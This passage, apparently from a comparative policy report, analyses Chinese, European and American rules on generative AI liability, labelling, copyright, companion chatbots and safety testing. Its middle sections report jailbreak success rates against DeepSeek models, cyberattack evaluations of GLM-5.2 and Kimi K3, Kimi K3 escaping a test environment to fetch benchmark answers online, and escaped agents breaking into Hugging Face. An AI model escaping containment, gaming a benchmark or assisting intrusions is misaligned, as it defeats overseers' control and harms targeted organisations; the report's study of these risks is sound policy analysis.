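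The distinction supports the Hangzhou court's view that a chatbot app is a service, but it is harder to apply to a talking toy that tells a child to put a coin in a socket. The toy is a physical product, but the danger comes from the same kind of text an app would display. A parent would argue that the toy is defective, and the manufacturer would argue that only the information was wrong.

If a defect in a car with driver assistance and the driver's carelessness together cause harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. A company that exaggerates what its driver assistance can do may also be liable to its customers, according to CCTV News 央视新闻 (2026) in *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则*.

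### Relief for open-source developers

Developers who publish their software for others to use can receive "appropriate" relief from liability. The court considers the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer has disclosed. A further provision lets a court find a developer or provider not liable at all for someone else's infringement if that developer or provider gave away some of the code modules needed to develop AI software and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. The drafters' reason, as An summarises it, is that such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with the code.

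In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting 游云庭 (2026) doubts that the main Chinese models meet the disclosure condition. You Yunting examined the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found general disclaimers of warranty and liability, but no description of the models' functions or risks. The lawyer recommends that developers state the intended uses, known limitations, possible harms such as illegal content, and prohibited uses. But the provision requires only a public explanation, so a developer could presumably publish one in the model's documentation and leave a standard licence unchanged.

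The words "some of the code modules" may be a bigger obstacle. They clearly fit a free tool for processing training data, but they fit a complete trained model less well, because its developer releases mostly a file of parameters. If courts read the words narrowly, the developer of such a model would have to rely on the general promise of appropriate relief.

The drafters' reasons for the exemption also do not apply to a company that runs its open model as a public chatbot. The company controls that service and may earn money from it, so it should owe the same duties as any other provider. Fang lists the exemption's limits for open and closed models among the points needing clearer rules.

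### The copyright questions the court left open

The court deliberately did not decide whether AI-generated content can have copyright, or whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. Li Jian said views had differed widely on both questions during the drafting.

Under the drafters' explanation, generated content qualifies for copyright only if a human created it, it is original, and it has some form of expression. Courts disagree about whether AI-assisted material meets these requirements, so one trial court's decision in Li v. Liu does not settle the question.

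Supporters of free use for training compare it to human learning. They argue that it does not interfere with the normal use of works and usually does not reproduce them, and that developers could not afford to get permission from so many scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes reproduce their training material or produce work that competes with it. They also argue that the Copyright Law leaves no room for an exception for training, and that training varies too much for a single rule, for instance between commercial and non-commercial projects.

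The court was more willing to take a position on personal information. Under Article 6, training on information that a person has lawfully made public is generally not an infringement if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses with a major effect on the person's rights require consent where the law provides for it.

Because the opinions do not address copyrighted works, a developer sued over an output takes a risk in defending itself. It has to disclose where its training data came from, and if the records show that it copied thousands of novels without permission, they may become evidence for a second claim. The developer cannot know whether that claim would succeed. According to Jiang, the court plans to guide judges on the open questions through reference cases and answers from its advice service before it settles on a rule.

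## What the output duties do for AI safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in AI policy it covers two different aims. One is to keep unlawful or harmful content away from people, such as a banned slogan, a made-up criminal conviction or a reply that encourages suicide. The other is to prevent severe harm, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or from an AI system that people can no longer stop. Progress on one may do little for the other, since a model that reliably avoids banned political content can still write working code for a cyberattack.

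China's binding rules on generative AI mostly serve the first aim. The Interim Measures, the Labelling Measures and the companion rules regulate what a service shows or does to its users, and the 2026 Opinions deal with content that infringes someone's rights. None of the 31 risks in the launch tests is specifically about weapons, hacking or loss of control. A model that gave out bomb recipes would probably fail, because the tests cover content that promotes terrorism or violence, but a model that could find and exploit a flaw in a web browser would probably pass. Article 285 of the Criminal Law punishes people who supply programs made specially for breaking into computers, and a general-purpose model hardly fits that description. The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law mentions risk monitoring, but only as a task for the state.

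Enforcement has had a similar focus. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links tougher enforcement in 2026 to the labelling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors.

### What China has on severe risks

Chinese officials take severe AI risks seriously, at least in their public statements. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the official discussion to a September 2024 framework, whose drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

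The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 replaced the 2024 text in September 2025. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the national computer emergency response centre released it under the CAC's guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes how the framework pairs nearly thirty risks with countermeasures. Under the framework, developers should leave sensitive data on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training to keep this knowledge from terrorists. The framework proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control, with humans keeping the final decision. It also grades risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

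The framework is not binding, so a provider can launch a service without testing for any of these dangers. Sheehan and Singer still expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They note that TC260 drafted a plan of standards within four months of the first framework, and that the labelling standards in that plan are already in force. But labelling is a weak precedent, because it was already a legal duty and concerns content. Wagner and Lindblad report in the newsletter *AI Safety in China* that TC260 had issued version 3.0 of the framework by 23 September 2026.

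In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. A TC260 report proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

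Companies can also volunteer for tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, extended its safety benchmark in February 2026 to give much more weight to severe risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies could register for tests in June and July and receive certificates.

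Industry commitments are even weaker. Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek did not take part when the companies renewed them in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on severe risks. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide.

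| Instrument | Severe risks covered | Does it bind anyone? | Must a provider test before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Weapons, loss of control, misuse of open models | No | No |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Agents that act improperly or escape control | Official guidance, probably not enforceable by itself | No specific test |
| Proposed agent standards | Mainly operational failures, some limits on autonomy | Not yet | Not yet |
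| CAICT benchmark and certificates | Frontier risks, alongside content and other tests | No | No, companies choose to register |
| Industry commitments | Frontier risks, in general terms | Only as a public promise | No legal duty |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | AI tools for creating malware or finding software flaws | Not yet | No, they would restrict exports |

### The case for content rules as a foundation

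Supporters of the content rules can argue that the rules have given China many of the tools it would need to control severe risks. The CAC already tests models before launch and can hold back those that fail. It could add questions about pathogens to those tests without a new agency or statute. Logs and verified identities would help the police find a user who had obtained attack code, and reports of illegal content could alert regulators to a new method of misuse. Companies have also had to learn how to change a model's behaviour when a regulator objects to it.

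The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which experts grade AI companies, offers some outside support for this view. No Chinese company placed in its top three, but its reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires. The report mentions binding rules on labelling and incident reporting.

The power to stop a service would transfer well to severe risks, but the tests would need more than new questions. The current refusal test allows a model a few failures. That may be tolerable for slogans, since one more does little damage, but a single good answer about a pathogen could be enough for an attacker. A duty to correct the model after discovering a bad output also comes too late if the user has already copied the answer. To measure hacking ability or loss of control, testers have to give a model tools and a long task in a closed environment and watch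 what it does.

### How Chinese models respond to dangerous requests

The most detailed public tests come from foreign governments, especially the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI works in its own political setting, and the commerce secretary used its first report on DeepSeek to announce that "American AI dominates". But its methods are specific enough to be useful.

That report, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American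 models.

Newer Chinese models do better on requests of that kind. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model from the Beijing company Z.ai in three ways:

- **Malicious requests.** The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
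- **Long technical tasks.** They gave it ten tasks in which it had to develop an attack from a known software flaw, with up to 300 turns for each. It never refused.
- **Sensitive biology.** It answered more questions, and in more detail, than the American models, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

The contrast between the first two results matters for the Chinese launch tests, which also consist of questions that a model should recognise as forbidden. A model can learn to refuse a request with an openly criminal purpose and still do the same work when it looks like ordinary engineering. Helping with such work is sometimes desirable, because security staff develop attacks to test their own systems.

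CAISI ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the American models' safeguards in their public versions, including any filters around them. Z.ai's own service may therefore refuse more requests than CAISI's copy did. The comparison still reflects the risk, because an attacker can also download GLM-5.2.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, just before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their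 outer safeguards switched off. The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company.

### The case that content rules miss the main dangers

Critics can argue that companies work on what the regulator checks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around Shanghai's main AI conference in July. Contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. Weapons misuse received little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were taking more interest. Developers generally treated safety as compliance and already found the rules burdensome.

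These are impressions from one conference, but they fit the incentives. A company that must satisfy officials about political content before it can launch, but faces no such requirement about weapons, will naturally deal with the political content first. It is harder to show that the rules *cause* the neglect, because writing 500 test questions costs a large developer very little, and without the content rules the company might have spent the money on a faster model. The neglect also isn't unique to China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, but also to xAI in the United States and to Mistral in France, which came last despite Europe's stricter safety legislation.

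*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces a platform that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, uses to track 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

The critics' best argument is that a model kept in-house needs no filing, even if it writes most of its developer's code or helps to train its successor. Yet loss of control could begin with such a model, before any launch. In a small example from August, Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A content filter would not have caught this, because the escape did not require any unlawful text.

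### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack data

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a measure that no Chinese launch test requires. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the environments where the model learns by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

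Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

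The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, so they removed only about a sixth of the gain. Most of the hacking ability evidently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored below DeepSeek's on this test, consistent with Moonshot's stated aim.

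The output duties probably had little influence on the decision. The government had proposed its export controls on AI hacking tools only a week earlier, too late to have shaped the training of such a large model, although Moonshot may have anticipated them. Moonshot was also under scrutiny over Kimi K3's escape. The effect of such a voluntary decision depends on what competitors do, since an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead.

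### Why open weights weaken a provider's duties

Moonshot filtered the training data because it was going to publish the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without going through Moonshot. But nearly all of a provider's duties depend on each request passing through the provider's own system, so that it can filter the answer, keep a log, suspend the user and correct the model.

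Suppose a criminal abroad downloads a Chinese model and asks it to attack a hospital's network. The developer does not see the request, so it cannot log or report it. Its keyword filter runs on its own servers, so it does not screen the request either. The model may still refuse because of its training, but CAISI warns that users can remove that behaviour from open weights. If the developer later trains a safer version, the criminal can keep the old one. The CAC can shut down the developer's chatbot, but this will not delete downloaded copies. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

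A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model takes on the duties of a provider. But private users, criminals and companies abroad that do not serve the Chinese public have no such duties. A developer that only publishes weights and runs no service could plausibly argue that it is not a provider either, and the 2026 Opinions promise open-source developers some relief from civil liability.

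Open weights also benefit security. The Straits Times reports that after escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure old software. A ban on open-weight releases would take these tools from defenders as well as attackers.

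Any effective duty would have to apply before the weights are published, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back. The framework's drafters recognised that criminals could train malicious models from open ones, but their answer was essentially to call for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The draft export controls could go further if regulators treated offering a model for download worldwide as an export, but Wagner and Lindblad do not expect the controls to end open releases. A mandatory test of hacking and weapons knowledge before publication would fill more of the gap, and the CAC could add it to an existing procedure.

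## How the Chinese duties compare with European and American law

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for severe risks, even if they publish the weights. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer runs these tests itself, whereas Chinese officials test a chatbot before they let it launch. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording.

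In the United States, states have written most of the rules. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension between the states and the federal government. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding on new AI bills, AI executives met President Trump to endorse industry self-regulation.

### Labels and hidden marks

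A Chinese provider has to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides these duties between the provider and the "deployer", a business or other body that uses the system. The provider must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a machine-readable way. The deployer must visibly disclose that content is AI-generated, but only for deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest. A newspaper is exempt from the text rule if someone reviews the article and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility for it.

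These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, gave them the extra time (Cooley, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

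The Act requires marks to be robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" but names no technique. A voluntary code of practice sets out a layered approach that combines digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). These watermarks are much more likely than China's required metadata to survive a screen recording. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that signatories also commit to offering a tool that checks whether content is AI-made.

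On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The computer maker Lenovo had signed, but ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

California's AI Transparency Act also became operative at the start of August. According to TechInformed, it applied to generative systems with more than a million monthly users and required a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not in text. The disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Providers also had to offer a free tool for recognising their own systems' output and let users add a visible label.

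An amending law, SB 1000, followed on 30 September. It took effect immediately as an urgency statute, according to CalMatters. The version before the Assembly in August would have extended the Act to smaller providers and dropped the optional visible label.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Provider, if content could mislead | Deployer, for deepfakes and some text | Optional for users under the original Act |
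| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark encouraged | Any effective method; the code combines metadata and watermarks | Hidden disclosure that is hard to remove |
| Text | Covered | Covered | Not covered by the original Act |
| Private person who posts AI content | Must declare it | No duty under Article 50 | No duty under the Act |
| Platforms | Must check metadata and notify viewers | No duty under Article 50 | Must let users inspect origin data from January 2027 |

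The Chinese system relies more on people seeing a label and on platforms passing it along, while the European and Californian systems focus more on making the hidden mark last. The Chinese approach is more useful to a viewer scrolling on a phone, provided the label survives until the upload. The European and Californian marks are better for a journalist willing to check a suspicious file.

California also partly addresses the problem of models that other companies run. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the hidden disclosure working. Under the original Act, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee had disabled the disclosure. This helps with business customers, but losing the licence will hardly deter a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

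### Complaints and removal

Every Chinese provider must have a channel for complaints about its own outputs. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a more detailed procedure, but mainly for hosts, the companies that store what their users supply. Under Article 16, anyone must be able to report illegal content to a host electronically, giving reasons and an exact location, such as a web address. Once a notice makes the illegality clear, the host risks liability unless it acts "expeditiously". China's notice rule for platforms works in much the same way.

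The DSA procedure fits a chatbot's answer badly, because no user wrote the answer and it has no web address. If a chatbot falsely says that a surgeon in Germany has lost her licence, she would probably turn to data protection law instead. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can demand that the company correct or erase false personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. China's 2026 Opinions give a surgeon in China a more direct claim, because a provider that ignores her notice has to pay for the harm.

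The DSA is better for users whose posts a platform wrongly removes. Platforms must give reasons, and all but the smallest must offer an internal appeal and let users take the dispute to an outside body. A Chinese platform mistook Tang's advice on summer jobs for AI text, and Tang had to sue to get the decision properly explained and reversed.

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 is much narrower than China's rules but sets a fixed deadline for removal. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. China's rules require only that providers act "promptly", so a victim may have to argue over whether a delay of four days was too long.

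The 48-hour rule mainly covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content, so it probably does not cover an image generator that only sends pictures to the customer who asked for them. The victim can get a fake taken down from a social network, but the Act does not let her require the generator to stop making new ones. A Chinese provider, by contrast, has to stop generating illegal content once it discovers the problem.

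### Companion chatbots

California passed its companion chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, about eleven weeks before China published its draft rules. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law on these services. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires annual reports from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

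| | China, from July 2026 | California, SB 243 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Everyone, after two hours | Known minors, every three hours |
| User who mentions suicide | Calming replies; in clear danger, contact with family or an emergency contact | Referral to a crisis service |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Allowed, with safeguards against sexual content |
| Main enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by people harmed by a violation |

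California's and China's rules on suicide reflect different choices about privacy. A California operator can comply by showing a crisis line number, and the user decides whether to call. A Chinese provider may have to tell the user's family, which might save someone who would never call a stranger but takes the decision away from the user.

California has since moved closer to China on children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119 ("Adam's Law"). The law requires operators to assess the risks to child users and verify ages, and sets default limits on how long a child can chat, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). It also requires independent child safety audits, whereas Chinese companies send their assessments to the CAC. According to WilmerHale, a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. China's companion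 rules create no such claim, so a family there must rely on the Civil Code.

### Copyright in generated text and pictures

The closest European parallel to the Guangzhou Ultraman ruling is a case in the Munich regional court. On 11 November 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the user who typed the prompt was responsible. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and had built and run the model that determined the output.

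The Munich court went further than any of the Chinese courts by finding a copy inside the model itself. It reasoned that the model's parameters contained the lyrics because the lyrics could be retrieved, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover this copy. The ruling was open to appeal. The Shanghai appeal court took the opposite view of a LoRA model, finding copying only when the model produces something similar to the original.

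Getty Images' loss against Stability AI in London, a week before the Munich ruling, concerned a different question, though press reports often contrast the two. Getty had dropped its claims about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and it had dropped its claims about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. The main remaining copyright question was whether importing the finished model into Britain counted as importing an "infringing copy". The judge ruled that it did not, because the model did not store Getty's photographs. The ruling therefore does not settle whether a provider is liable when its service draws a protected character. Getty later received permission to appeal.

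American studios have taken the question of who makes the picture to court. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in Los Angeles over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions. They accuse it of copying the characters itself or, alternatively, of contributing to copying by its users. Midjourney argues fair use, a flexible American exception to copyright. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery also sued MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that helped draft the security standard for generative AI. At the start of 2026, neither case had produced a ruling on the question.

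The US Supreme Court has since made the studios' alternative claim harder. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, it held that a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, for instance by encouraging them. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. The Hangzhou platform lost because it should have known what users were doing, so it might have won under the American test, although its "IP Works" section looks a lot like encouragement. Damages can also be much higher in America, where a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, compared with the roughly $1,400 that the Guangzhou website paid.

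### False statements about people

The first major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot resembles the campus case in Hangzhou. In 2023, ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The journalist quickly established that this was false and did not publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew. It also found that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

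A pending claim against Google is more like the Nanjing lawyer's. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that customers cancelled contracts because Google's AI summaries included a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Readers had no reason to doubt the summaries, so the reasoning in the Walters case would help Google much less.

By early 2026, no American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's defamatory statement. Companies have settled some claims, as Meta did with the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025. Courts have not yet decided whether Section 230, the law that protects American platforms from liability for other people's content, covers text that a company's own model generates. Even if it does not, a public figure who sues must prove that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A notice can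 help prove this, but the United States has no equivalent of the Chinese notice rule for chatbots.

German courts have been quicker to treat an output as the company's own statement. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. Grok had posted the claim on its own public account, which made the claim easier to attribute to xAI. Treating outputs this way is close to Cheng Xiao's position in the Chinese debate. In Germany, an order to stop does not require fault, and neither did the order to apologise in the Beijing voice case.

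Data protection law can help where defamation law cannot, because a complaint does not depend on anyone else having read the false statement. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his sons. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy rule.

### Software as a product

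The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Unlike the chatbot user in Hangzhou, someone injured by software will therefore not have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, the court can presume either. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

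The contrast is smaller than it looks because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover purely economic loss or damage to reputation. The student's relative who complained about a missing campus would also lose in Europe, and the Nanjing lawyer would have to rely on other law.

The directive is hard to apply to a chatbot that tells a man with kidney disease to take a dangerous painkiller, because information is not a product under the directive's preamble. The EU's top court reached the same result under the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice hurt her foot, and the court held that the wrong advice did not make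 the newspaper a defective product.

A chatbot company will argue that its answer is like the newspaper column. The patient can reply that the column's error was in the text, whereas his chatbot gave bad advice because the software failed to check for kidney disease. If courts accept the patient's argument, European law will be much more generous to injured users than Chinese law. If they reject it, the directive will mostly help people hurt by cars, robots and medical devices, which Chinese product law already covers. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier.

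American courts have begun to distinguish claims about an app's design from claims about what it says. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

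### Where the resemblance ends

Some European law now requires filtering. The EU banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, after a scandal in late 2025 over Grok undressing people in photographs (The Next Web, *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice, and the ban applies from December 2026.

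The ban also covers general-purpose systems. According to Osborne Clarke, a company may not market a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that people report. China's Interim Measures contain similar requirements.

The EU ban covers two narrowly defined kinds of image that harm the people shown, whereas China also requires companies to screen for political content before launch. No European or American authority keeps a list of political opinions that a chatbot must refuse to express.

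European law would make such a list hard to introduce. Article 8 of the DSA prohibits any general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. A chatbot provider may not count as an intermediary for text its own model writes, so this article might not protect it. Freedom of expression under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would be the stronger obstacle. The closest EU rule is the DSA's requirement that very large platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Although critics call this indirect censorship, it forbids no particular views, and platforms can challenge the Commission's decisions in independent courts.

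In the United States, a law that required models to avoid criticising the government would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Narrower rules may also violate it. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content in elections, in a case brought by a creator of political parodies.

Required labels can raise the same problem, since the government is making a company speak. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that a technology trade group is challenging mental health warnings on social media, saying they force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the state. A neutral statement of fact is easier to defend. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block a California law on disclosing training data, which xAI had challenged, and that the state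 has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. The label "This picture is AI-generated" seems closer to a training data disclosure than to a health warning.

### Convergence and copying

The best argument that the three systems are converging is that they keep adopting the same measures despite their different politics. All three now require hidden marks in generated media. China and California require companion apps to remind users to take breaks, and both have tightened protection for minors. Judges in Guangzhou and Munich held AI companies responsible for copying even though users had typed the prompts. Providers that sell worldwide have a reason to push for further convergence, because they would rather build one marking system than three.

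The best argument against convergence is that the same technique can serve opposite purposes, so shared techniques are weak evidence that the laws are becoming alike. A hidden mark in a video helps a viewer in Paris decide whether to trust it, and in China the mark can also help an investigator find the user who made it. A complaint channel protects a defamed surgeon, but it can also bring a dissident's chat to the authorities, because Chinese providers must report illegal content.

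Both arguments are partly right. The techniques are clearly converging. The liability rules overlap on copyright, where several courts look at who controlled the output, but they differ on defamation and may soon differ on injuries. Both sides aim to prevent fraud, sexual abuse and harm to children, but their purposes differ on political speech, and nothing in the recent laws on either side suggests that this difference is shrinking.

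There is some direct evidence of borrowing in this field, though most of it does not involve China. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules said California's Act had played "an instrumental role" in their work, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Becker wrote the Act and has an interest in promoting its influence, but the statement is the chairs' own. The clearest Chinese borrowing is the much older notice rule, which descends from the takedown procedure in the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Chinese regulators adapted that procedure in 2006, and the Supreme People's Court has now extended the rule to chatbots' false statements, which the 1998 Act never covered.

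The evidence suggests that governments adopted rules on labels and companion apps because they faced the same problems at about the same time, rather than because they copied each other. China first required labels on deepfakes in rules of November 2019, and the European Commission proposed its own disclosure duty in April 2021, but these dates are not evidence of copying. Chinese officials had probably read California's SB 243 before they published their draft rules on companion apps, but SB 243 contains nothing like the draft's ban on virtual partners for minors or its duty to contact a user's family.

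Even the shared techniques are not yet compatible. The Chinese standard puts its label in its own metadata field, while many Western companies use the C2PA format. A video can carry both, but European detection tools are not required to read the Chinese field, and a Chinese platform that finds only C2PA data may treat the clip as only "suspected" of being AI-made.
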